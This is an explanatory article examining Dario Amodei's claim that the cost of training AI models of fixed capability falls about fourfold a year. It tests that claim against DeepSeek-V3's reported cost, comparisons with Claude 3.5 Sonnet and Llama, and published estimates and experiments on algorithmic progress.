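# "Shifting the curve": Dario Amodei's claim that AI efficiency gains are spent on more capable models

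## Amodei's argument and its application to DeepSeek

"Shifting the curve" is Dario Amodei's phrase for the steady fall in the cost of training an AI model of a given ability. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used it in a January 2025 essay, where he argued that this cost falls about fourfold a year and that developers spend the savings on more capable models.

Amodei was responding to the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that the hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023. In December 2024, DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 and said it had cost about $6 million to train. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) places V3 at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons in writing before it answers. The policy analyst Gregory Allen recounts in *DeepSeek* (2025) that within a week,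 DeepSeek's app led Apple's US download chart and the chip designer Nvidia lost more than $600 billion, or about 17%, of its market value in a single day. Many commentators concluded that if a model close to the best costs only $6 million to train, the world will need fewer chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, and that DeepSeek's releases made limits on chip sales to China even more important.

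### Scaling laws, shifting the curve and shifting the paradigm

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This stage has usually used most of the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) involved. Reinforcement learning may follow. According to the research institute Epoch AI, R1 wrote a group of answers to each question during this stage. Simple rules scored most of the answers, for example by running the code or checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. Training then pushed the model towards the answers that scored above the group's average.

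Amodei's account of progress starts from scaling laws: with everything else held equal, more spending on training gives smoothly better results across a range of tasks. He illustrates this with invented numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending buys another 20 points, so the scaling curve, meaning the relation between what a developer spends on training and how capable the model becomes, has a simple formula in this example:

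score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(spend ÷ $1 million)

This is a toy example, since it reaches 100% at $10 billion and would then keep rising, but it makes the next step easy to follow.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability at a lower cost, such as changing the model's architecture or running it more efficiently on the chips. New generations of hardware also lower the cost. Amodei calls the factor by which an innovation cuts this cost its "compute multiplier". He writes that leading companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes find 2x, and occasionally find 10x. Multipliers compound if they do not overlap, so two 2x multipliers in a year, or seven or eight of about 1.2x, would be enough for a fourfold gain.

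After a fourfold shift, each dollar buys what four dollars did before, so the formula becomes 20 + 20 × log₁₀(4 × spend ÷ $1 million). A developer can then reach 60% for $25 million instead of $100 million, or still spend $100 million and reach about 72%. It can also choose an amount in between, such as $50 million for 66%.

Amodei's argument makes one claim about how far the curve shifts each year and another about developers reinvesting the savings in better models. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. If the curve moved only twofold a year, developers might still spend all the savings on better models. If it moved fourfold, they might cut their budgets because nobody would pay for smarter models. Measurements of models bear on the rate claim, but the reinvestment claim needs evidence about budgets.

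Amodei argues that companies reinvest efficiency gains because a more intelligent system is worth so much that they move along the curve as fast as their money allows. He makes a weaker and a stronger version of this claim without distinguishing them. The weaker version is that the gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", which would be true even if a company's budget stayed at $100 million. The stronger version is that the shift typically causes companies to spend more, which requires that budgets rise and that the savings cause the rise. He made the stronger claim the following month in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, saying that spending had grown faster than costs had fallen.

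The same shift also helps developers who could never have spent $100 million. A newcomer with $25 million can now reach 60%, while the richest developer reaches 72%. Epoch AI calls the newcomer's gain the "access effect" and the way efficiency improves the results of large training runs the "performance effect". DeepSeek's release drew attention to the access effect, and the sell-off in chip stocks is easiest to explain if investors overlooked the performance effect.

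Amodei's remaining dynamic, shifting the paradigm, in which developers occasionally find something new to scale, explains R1. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they also began scaling reinforcement learning on written reasoning. Spending on this second stage was still tiny, so raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million brought very large gains, and for a while several companies could achieve them. Epoch AI estimates that turning V3 into R1 took about $1 million of chip time, although the figure depends on a guess about how many answers the model generated per step. The cost argument rests on V3, even though R1 was the model that alarmed investors.

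### Where the fourfold figure comes from

Amodei presents the rate as a guess. He starts from a 2020 estimate by his team at the time, which put the gain from better algorithms at 1.68x a year. He writes that progress has probably sped up a good deal since then, and that the old number did not take "efficiency and hardware" into account. He then writes, "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year." He gives no derivation beyond a link to another estimate.

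It is unclear whether the 4x is the successor to the 1.68x, a rate for better algorithms and software with chips held constant, or covers everything that makes a given capability cheaper, including cheaper computation. I think the wording favours the broader reading, because Amodei counts new hardware among the things that shift the curve, faults the older figure for leaving hardware out, and puts dollars on the curve's horizontal axis.

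Other writers have taken the narrower reading of Amodei's 4x figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists it beside two estimates of algorithmic efficiency, equivalent to about 2.8x and 3x a year.

Dividing the fourfold total by the hardware gain leaves the algorithmic share. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, that share is 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1x. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, which Allen cites as Moore's law, hardware improves 1.4x a year and the share is 2.8x. The broad reading therefore implies an algorithmic rate of about 3x a year, close to the other two estimates. Over three years, a rate of 3x compounds to 27x, while 4x compounds to 64x. The objection that 4x is impossibly high is also stronger against the narrow reading.

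### What DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the training would cost $5.576 million.

The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported fits V3's design, although some people suspected the company of hiding the true cost. V3 is a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It sends each token to only a few specialised parts, so only 37 billion parameters are active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek's chips would have had to run at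 about 23% of their theoretical speed to finish in the reported time, which is unremarkable, and finds no evidence of under-reporting. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours from its own scaling formulas.

Anyone can inspect the size of V3, as Amodei points out in a footnote, but not the number of tokens used to train it. Cost rises in proportion to tokens, so if DeepSeek had used twice as many as it reported, training would have cost about $11 million. That would make V3 less remarkable and support Amodei's argument.

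The $5.576 million covers one successful training run and excludes the earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek stated in a passage quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Amodei objects to the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost US companies billions, because it compares one company's training run with other companies' entire spending. He cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. That report, *DeepSeek Debates*, by the semiconductor analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts the spending on servers higher, at about $1.6 billion. V3's training used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that fleet. Epoch AI found in 2026 that final training runs also made up a minority of research computing costs at all three companies it could examine, including the Chinese developers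 MiniMax and Z.ai.

Amodei concludes from this that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of US labs. This seems generous. According to Allen's summary of the same report, 30,000 of the 50,000 chips were H20s, which Amodei told ChinaTalk were not suitable for training. DeepSeek also shared its chips with High-Flyer's trading business, and had not confirmed any of the numbers.

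### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei compares V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he writes cost "a few $10M's" to train. He estimates V3's expected cost from two factors, elapsed time and quality. With costs falling 4x a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have become 3-4x cheaper to train by January 2025. He also judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about 2x on the scaling curve, so the older methods could have produced a model of V3's quality for half of Sonnet's cost. In the toy example, halving the cost lowers the score by 6 points. Multiplying the two factors gives 6-8x, and Amodei uses the upper end, writing that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost 8x less than Sonnet. He concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

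Amodei's time factor is too large by his own dates. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, which gives about 3-4x. But DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and Amodei puts the gap between the two models at 7 to 10 months. At a fourfold yearly rate, that gap gives 4^(7/12) to 4^(10/12), or 2.2-3.2x. With the quality discount included, the trend implies that V3 should have cost 4.5-6.3x less than Sonnet.

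How much less V3 actually cost than Sonnet depends on Sonnet's exact training cost, which Anthropic has not published. If "a few $10M's" means $20-40 million, V3 was 3.6-7.2x cheaper, a range that extends beyond the prediction at both ends. V3 was behind the trend if Sonnet cost less than about $25 million, and ahead of it if Sonnet cost more than about $35 million. At a rate of 3x a year instead of 4x, those thresholds fall to about $21 million and $28 million. "Roughly on trend" is still plausible after the correction, but "probably not even that" holds only if Sonnet's cost was near the low end of the range.

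Amodei's argument also depends on the quality discount, which is his own judgement and isn't based on any published measurement. He sets it at 2x, which he calls generous to DeepSeek, and reports that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. Yet he also applies the discount when comparing V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Patel and colleagues accept that V3 beat. Without the discount, the trend predicts a saving of only 2.2-3.2x, and V3 exceeds that if Sonnet cost $20 million or more to train. Two outside assessments are closer to Amodei's. Epoch AI put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading US laboratories in software efficiency, and Allen compared its models to the best American ones of mid-2024.

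Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could also distort the calculation. If DeepSeek learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, then part of V3's quality came from work OpenAI had paid for, and V3's low cost overstates how far DeepSeek's own methods had shifted the curve. Patel and colleagues believe some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. Amodei takes no position on this in the essay, and told ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at the evidence.

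Amodei cites GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a precedent for such savings. Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, scored higher on almost all benchmarks, and cost customers about 10x less to use. That is equivalent to a 6.3x price reduction per year, faster than his trend. But prices include the seller's profit margin, which can make a large difference. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 when OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1, and Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's markup. The GPT-4 example shows that customers were getting more for their money, but it is only weak evidence of what training cost.

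### The comparison with Llama

V3 looks like a leap when compared with another American model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Unlike Anthropic, Meta published its model's training compute, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3 came out five months later and, in Epoch AI's assessment, matched or beat Llama on about a tenth of the compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train and Llama took 30.84 million, even though Llama's chips were if anything better. At 4x a year, five months of progress should have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8, whereas a tenfold cut should have taken 20 months.

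| V3 compared with | Time gap | Quality discount | Saving expected at 4x a year | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amodei's time factor | 9-12 months | 2x | 6-8x | 3.6-7.2x, if Sonnet cost $20-40 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gap between the models | 7-10 months | 2x | 4.5-6.3x | the same |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal quality | 7-10 months | none | 2.2-3.2x | the same |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 months | none | 1.8x | about 10x |

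A natural reply is that Llama used its compute inefficiently. Meta chose a "dense" design, in which all 405 billion parameters are used for every token, over a mixture of experts because it wanted training to be as stable as possible. As a result, Llama needed 2,448 billion operations per token and V3 needed 250 billion, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*. The two models trained on similar amounts of text (15.6 and 14.8 trillion tokens), so this difference accounts for nearly all of the gap in compute. Mixtures of experts were also not new, since Meta's paper cites work on them from 2017.

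The reply is good but does not settle everything. The design explains how V3 saved computation, but not how it maintained its quality with so few active parameters. That required DeepSeek's own improvements, and Epoch AI suspects that better data also helped. Interconnects judged that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of engineering well. If Anthropic and OpenAI were among them, the best American practice was already far ahead of Llama, and V3 was a much smaller advance over it. Neither company has published the figures needed to check this. V3 looks ordinary on a trend drawn through the most efficient model of each date, but extraordinary on one drawn through the models whose compute is public, and comparing any single pair of models cannot show which trend is right.

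## Estimates from released models

A trend across many models is a better test of Amodei's rate than a comparison between V3 and one rival. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate such a trend, and most of them measure algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. This includes gains from better data but not from cheaper chips, so the figure to compare with their estimates is 4x a year on the narrow reading of Amodei's guess and about 3x on the broad one.

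### Two ways to draw the trend

In the simpler method, the researcher picks a level of capability, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), and finds the first model that reached it and how much compute its training took. A later model sets a new record if it reaches the same level with less training compute than any earlier model that did. The researcher plots the compute of these record models against their release dates, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. If the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP and the record two years later was 10²⁴, compute fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2x a year. Repeating this at other levels gives a set of rates, and the researcher must then choose how to combine them.

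The alternative is a regression, which fits one formula to all the models at once. A common choice is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of adding compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Amodei's toy example has the same form, with dollars in place of compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Because k sits in an exponent, a small error in it changes the answer a great deal. It is also hard to estimate. Newer models have usually had both more compute and better algorithms, and a regression cannot easily tell which of the two made them better.

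Both methods need every model's training compute, capability score and release date, but only the date is easy to find. Anson Ho explains in a 2026 survey for Epoch AI that companies often keep the compute secret, and that models max out benchmarks too quickly for anyone to compare releases several years apart on the same test. The fixed-capability method may therefore depend on a handful of models per line, and one odd pair can produce an absurd result. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold gain over a full year gives a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

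### The early estimates

Amodei's starting figure of 1.68x a year comes from the fixed-capability method. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which is 1.68x a year (2^(12/16)). They studied image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, so the figure is not direct evidence about language models.

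In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues fitted a regression to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given pretraining result halved about every 8 months. That is 2.8x a year, which later writers usually round to 3x. Ho's survey keeps the central estimate but gives a 95% interval of 1.5-64x, wider than the original because it uses updated data.

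Even that interval may be too narrow. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, criticised one of Ho's papers for assuming that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Some have better ones, which can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, a regression attributes some of the software's effect to compute, so it overestimates k and underestimates the rate of progress. Both errors are reversed if developers with little compute have the best software. Ho accepts that growth could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate and calls the point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If "nine times slower" refers to growth on a logarithmic scale, 3x a year would become about 1.13x.

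### The newer estimates

Individual benchmarks are useful for only a short time, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, which separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms. Only three such families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's Llama with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

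Estimates differ widely among the three model families. The original Llama implies 5x a year, Llama 2 4x and Llama 3.1 20x, and the paper does not explain the last figure. The full range is 1-50x. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives only 2.7x, with an interval of 1.1-6.5x, but this approach attributes some algorithmic progress to compute and so underestimates the rate. As a check, Ho and colleagues also applied the fixed-capability method at ten levels. This gave rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of 10x, but they trust these results less than the regression.

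Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability using the "time horizon" devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at a similar slope in both. In their framework, the growth of the time horizon equals this slope times the combined growth of compute and algorithms. They attribute the growth that compute cannot account for to algorithmic progress, which they estimate at about 3.5x a year. Ho's survey lists the result as 3x, with an interval of 2-40x.

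Aaron Scher reached a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He applied the fixed-capability method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The median rate across capability levels was 16x a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement was about 60x.

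Critics of the post objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The objection is reasonable, because both used a lot of compute for their capability. Llama used about ten times as much as V3 for similar results, and a line that starts from such an inefficient model falls steeply once a model of ordinary efficiency matches it. For the following year, Scher expected 20x, which is lower than the headline figure, with an 80% interval of 2-200x.

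Scher also states that this is the rate for catching up to an existing capability. A developer catching up can copy published methods and distil stronger models, but a developer trying to build the most capable model yet has no stronger model to distil. Catch-up rates therefore measure the access effect and may overstate the performance effect.

These rates are still the right ones for judging V3, because it was catching up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 16x a year, a gap of 7 to 10 months predicts a saving of 5-10x, and the actual saving was 3.6-7.2x if Sonnet cost $20-40 million. If Scher's median is right, then, Amodei was right to call V3 on trend at best, even without his quality discount. The comparison with Llama supports him less, because even 60x a year predicts a saving of only 5.5x over five months, about half of what V3 achieved.

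Ho's survey ends with a personal best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2-50x. This covers all of training, including post-training (everything after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning), which the other estimates capture only in part because companies publish so little about it. Ho partly supports the guess by comparing two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies a rate of 2-5x a year. Ho also cites agreement with Amodei as a reason to believe the rate is several times a year, so the survey is not a fully independent check on him.

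Ho also has doubts about rates this high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10x a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look that different. Better data, including text written by stronger models, may explain much of the gap, and so may scale-dependent innovations, whose efficiency gains grow with training compute.

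### Why falling prices are weaker evidence

The price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen faster than 4x a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that it falls about 5-10x a year. The drop from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Amodei cites, equivalent to 6.3x a year, is therefore typical.

Part of this fall reflects thinner profit margins and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can download and sell access to. They then divided the fall for these models by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year.

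This is close to the algorithmic share of Amodei's 4x on the broad reading, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the 3x describes the cost of running a model and Amodei's claim concerns the cost of training one. These costs can move in opposite directions. For example, training a small model on far more text than usual raises the training cost but produces a model that is cheap to run.

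Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, widens the gap further. DistilBERT, an early example in Ho's survey, kept 97% of the capabilities of an older language model, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT, but someone had to train BERT first. If many of today's cheap models were made this way, distillation could explain much of the 3x. Prices would then mostly reflect the cost of reproducing an existing capability rather than the cost of creating it.

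The same study found that while the price of a fixed capability fell, the price of running the most advanced models rose 3-18x a year, because the models grew larger and did more reasoning. This fits Amodei's claim that developers spend efficiency gains on more capable models, but it concerns the cost of using models and provides little evidence about training budgets.

### OpenAI's loss record

All these estimates depend on benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. Its chief scientist introduced the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post on shared safety standards, where he argued that developers should compare their models by this measure. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to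 the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A fall of 0.1 means that the model typically gives the right token about 10% more probability than before.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The multiple depends on the fitting method, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

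In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI measured perplexity on a small test set and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between early and later models. That change came in 2024, so it cannot explain a break in 2026.

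If the break is real, algorithmic progress may have suddenly sped up, perhaps because AI systems had begun to help with the research. The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this explanation, delayed research and delayed scaling arrived together, and the steep line after February makes up for the earlier flat one. gw does not claim to know this is true, but it fits the timing well and requires no change in the underlying rate of discovery.

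Loss figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because loss depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date. Suppose a new model's loss is what the old methods would have achieved with 100 times the compute. OpenAI might have used 100 times the compute with no gain in efficiency, ten times the compute with methods ten times as efficient, or the same compute with methods 100 times as efficient. Telling these apart requires the training compute of each model, which the published chart leaves out. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help considerably in measuring the shift in OpenAI's curve.

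The flat stretch before 2026 also does not prove that algorithms stood still. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break to match the one in loss.

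### Where 4x falls in the estimates

| Estimate | Method | Rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Regression | 3x | 1.5-64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression, k from Llama families | 6x | 1-50x |
| The same | Regression, k from all models | 2.7x | 1.1-6.5x |
| The same | Fixed capability | 10x | 2-400x |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on time horizons | 3-3.5x | 2-40x |
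| Scher, 2025 | Fixed capability, then judgement | 16-60x measured, 20x expected | 2-200x |
| Ho's survey, 2026 | Judgement | 10x | 2-50x |

Amodei's 4x lies inside every interval in the table. Among the results above, the main exception is the Llama 3.1 fit on its own, whose interval of 7-50x excludes it. But every rate from 2x to 6.5x also lies inside all the table's intervals, including the 3x that the broad reading implies for algorithms, so these studies cannot confirm Amodei's number or show which reading of it is right. Several of the newer central estimates are higher than 4x, so he may have been too cautious, but the highest come from the fixed-capability method, where a few inefficient models can steepen the fitted trend and distillation can make catching up with existing models look like new discovery. The remaining uncertainty is large in practice because 2x a year compounds to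 a saving of 8x over three years, and 6.5x a year to about 275x.

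## Controlled experiments and the dispute over the fourfold rate

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one improvement. An experimenter can instead train models with an old recipe and a new one under the same conditions, and measure how much more compute the old recipe needs to match the new one. But few researchers can afford to repeat a training run with one ingredient changed when each run costs tens of millions of dollars, so the public experiments use very small models.

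### Old recipes against new ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated the sources of the progress measured by Ho and colleagues, whose regression implied a total gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a modern language model with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its improvements, one at a time, for the methods they had replaced. Moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer gave a gain of 1.87x. A newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) gave 1.67x, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x.

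The largest change was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Multiplying all the separate gains predicts a total of 21.7x, but the researchers found only 7.9x when they compared the modern model with the LSTM directly. Improvements overlap, so a developer who multiplies compute multipliers measured one by one will overestimate the total. Including published estimates for changes the team did not test (2x for mixtures of experts, 3x for data and 1.6x for tokenizers) raises the figure to about 76x, which is still 290 times smaller than Ho's.

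Much of the missing factor appeared when they varied the amount of compute. For each design they fitted the curve

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss on unseen text, C is training compute, 1.9 is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large, so 7.9x at around 10¹⁵ FLOP becomes about 30x at 3 × 10¹⁶.

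Another gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. A 2020 paper on scaling laws, which Amodei co-wrote, advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should have put more of that compute into training on more text. The correction makes little difference to small training runs.

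Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. At that scale, the move from the LSTM to the early Transformer accounts for a 352x gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7x and everything else for 2.6x. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year over 11 years. They compared this with Ho's 2.8x a year, but the comparison exaggerates the shortfall. A gain of 22,000x equals 2.8x a year over slightly less than ten years, but 2.5x a year over the same 11 years.

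The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest models in the experiment had about 29 million parameters and used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budget in question. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25% either way, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The yearly rate varies much less, from 1.8x to 2.6x. The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gave a total of 6,930x, about twice the revised total, but its yearly rate of 2.2x was only slightly higher.

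A harder problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost none learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from slopes measured on such small models.

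### How a steeper curve can look like new invention

A scale-dependent innovation tilts the scaling curve instead of shifting it sideways by the same factor at every budget. Suppose that in Amodei's toy example an invention raises the gain from each tenfold increase in spending from 20 points to 24, and leaves the score at $1 million unchanged:

| Spending | Old score | New score | Cost of the new score with old methods | Multiplier |
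|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 20% | $1 million | 1x |
| $10 million | 40% | 44% | $16 million | 1.6x |
| $100 million | 60% | 68% | $250 million | 2.5x |
| $1 billion | 80% | 92% | $4 billion | 4x |

A developer that adopts the invention at $1 million and then increases its spending tenfold each year will appear to become 1.6x more efficient every year, even though it has invented nothing since the start.

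The measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with dense Transformers, because the team assumes that the mixture of experts gives a constant 2x advantage. That assumption is doubtful, because other estimates are higher and increase with compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another of 20x at 10²⁰. It also reports that in the first version of the experiment, efficiency gains were 21,400x with the historical increase in compute but only 155x with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

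A company that is scaling up really does save money, because getting the same result with the old methods would cost far more. But a developer with few chips gains less from the same invention. This limits the access effect, although DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was large enough to get most of the benefit.

How far scale dependence inflates Amodei's own number depends on how Anthropic measures efficiency, which he does not explain. Tom Davidson of Forethought guesses at the usual method in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and next year's with 3 × 10²⁵. If last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, the company records a gain of about 3x. Testing the new methods at last year's smaller budget might give 2.5x instead. The reasoning is sound, because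 a comparison with last year's recipe includes only one year of scale dependence, whereas a comparison with the LSTM includes a decade of it. If Amodei's 4x came from comparisons like this, the experiments on LSTMs do little to discredit it.

### Better data and better recipes

Gundlach's team trained every model on the same collection of text, so its experiments could not measure the effect of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han varied both the model recipe and the training text. They took a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest pair was the recipe for GPT-2 with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was OLMo-2 with UltraFineWeb, a much larger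 collection filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by 12.0x (1.51x a year), and six years of better recipes cut it by 3.7x (1.24x a year). Multiplying the two gains gives 44x, or 1.88x a year, but Patel and Han report a combined rate of only 1.57x a year. That rate implies a joint gain of about 15x over the six years, about a third of the product. According to a footnote, they got it by comparing the 2019 data and recipe together with the 2025 data and recipe together.

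Overlap would explain the difference, as it did in Gundlach's experiments. Once the new data is used, the new recipe adds only about 1.25x. This seems to conflict with Patel and Han's view that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. Their evidence is a different test, in which separate data and recipe effects accounted for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, at a smaller budget and with a single run for each combination. The direct comparison is the better guide to the yearly rate.

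Data may not matter three times as much as recipes in the largest models. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity. Large models can absorb more mediocre text, and strict filtering may make them train on the same pages dozens of times. Many recipe changes are meant to stop very large training runs from breaking down, which has no benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also leaves out text written by AI models and material bought from human experts. Patel and Han expect their 1.57x figure to understate progress for several of these reasons.

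### Byrnes's objection

None of these experiments comes close to 4x a year, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that the figure can be right. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes points out that Amodei has worked mainly on Transformers for at least seven years, over which a fourfold annual gain would compound to 4⁷, or about 16,000x. Byrnes can find only about 10x in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He estimates up to 3x from mixtures of experts, less than 1.5x from the smaller changes that Gundlach tested, and perhaps 2x from tricks that Gundlach's paper left out.

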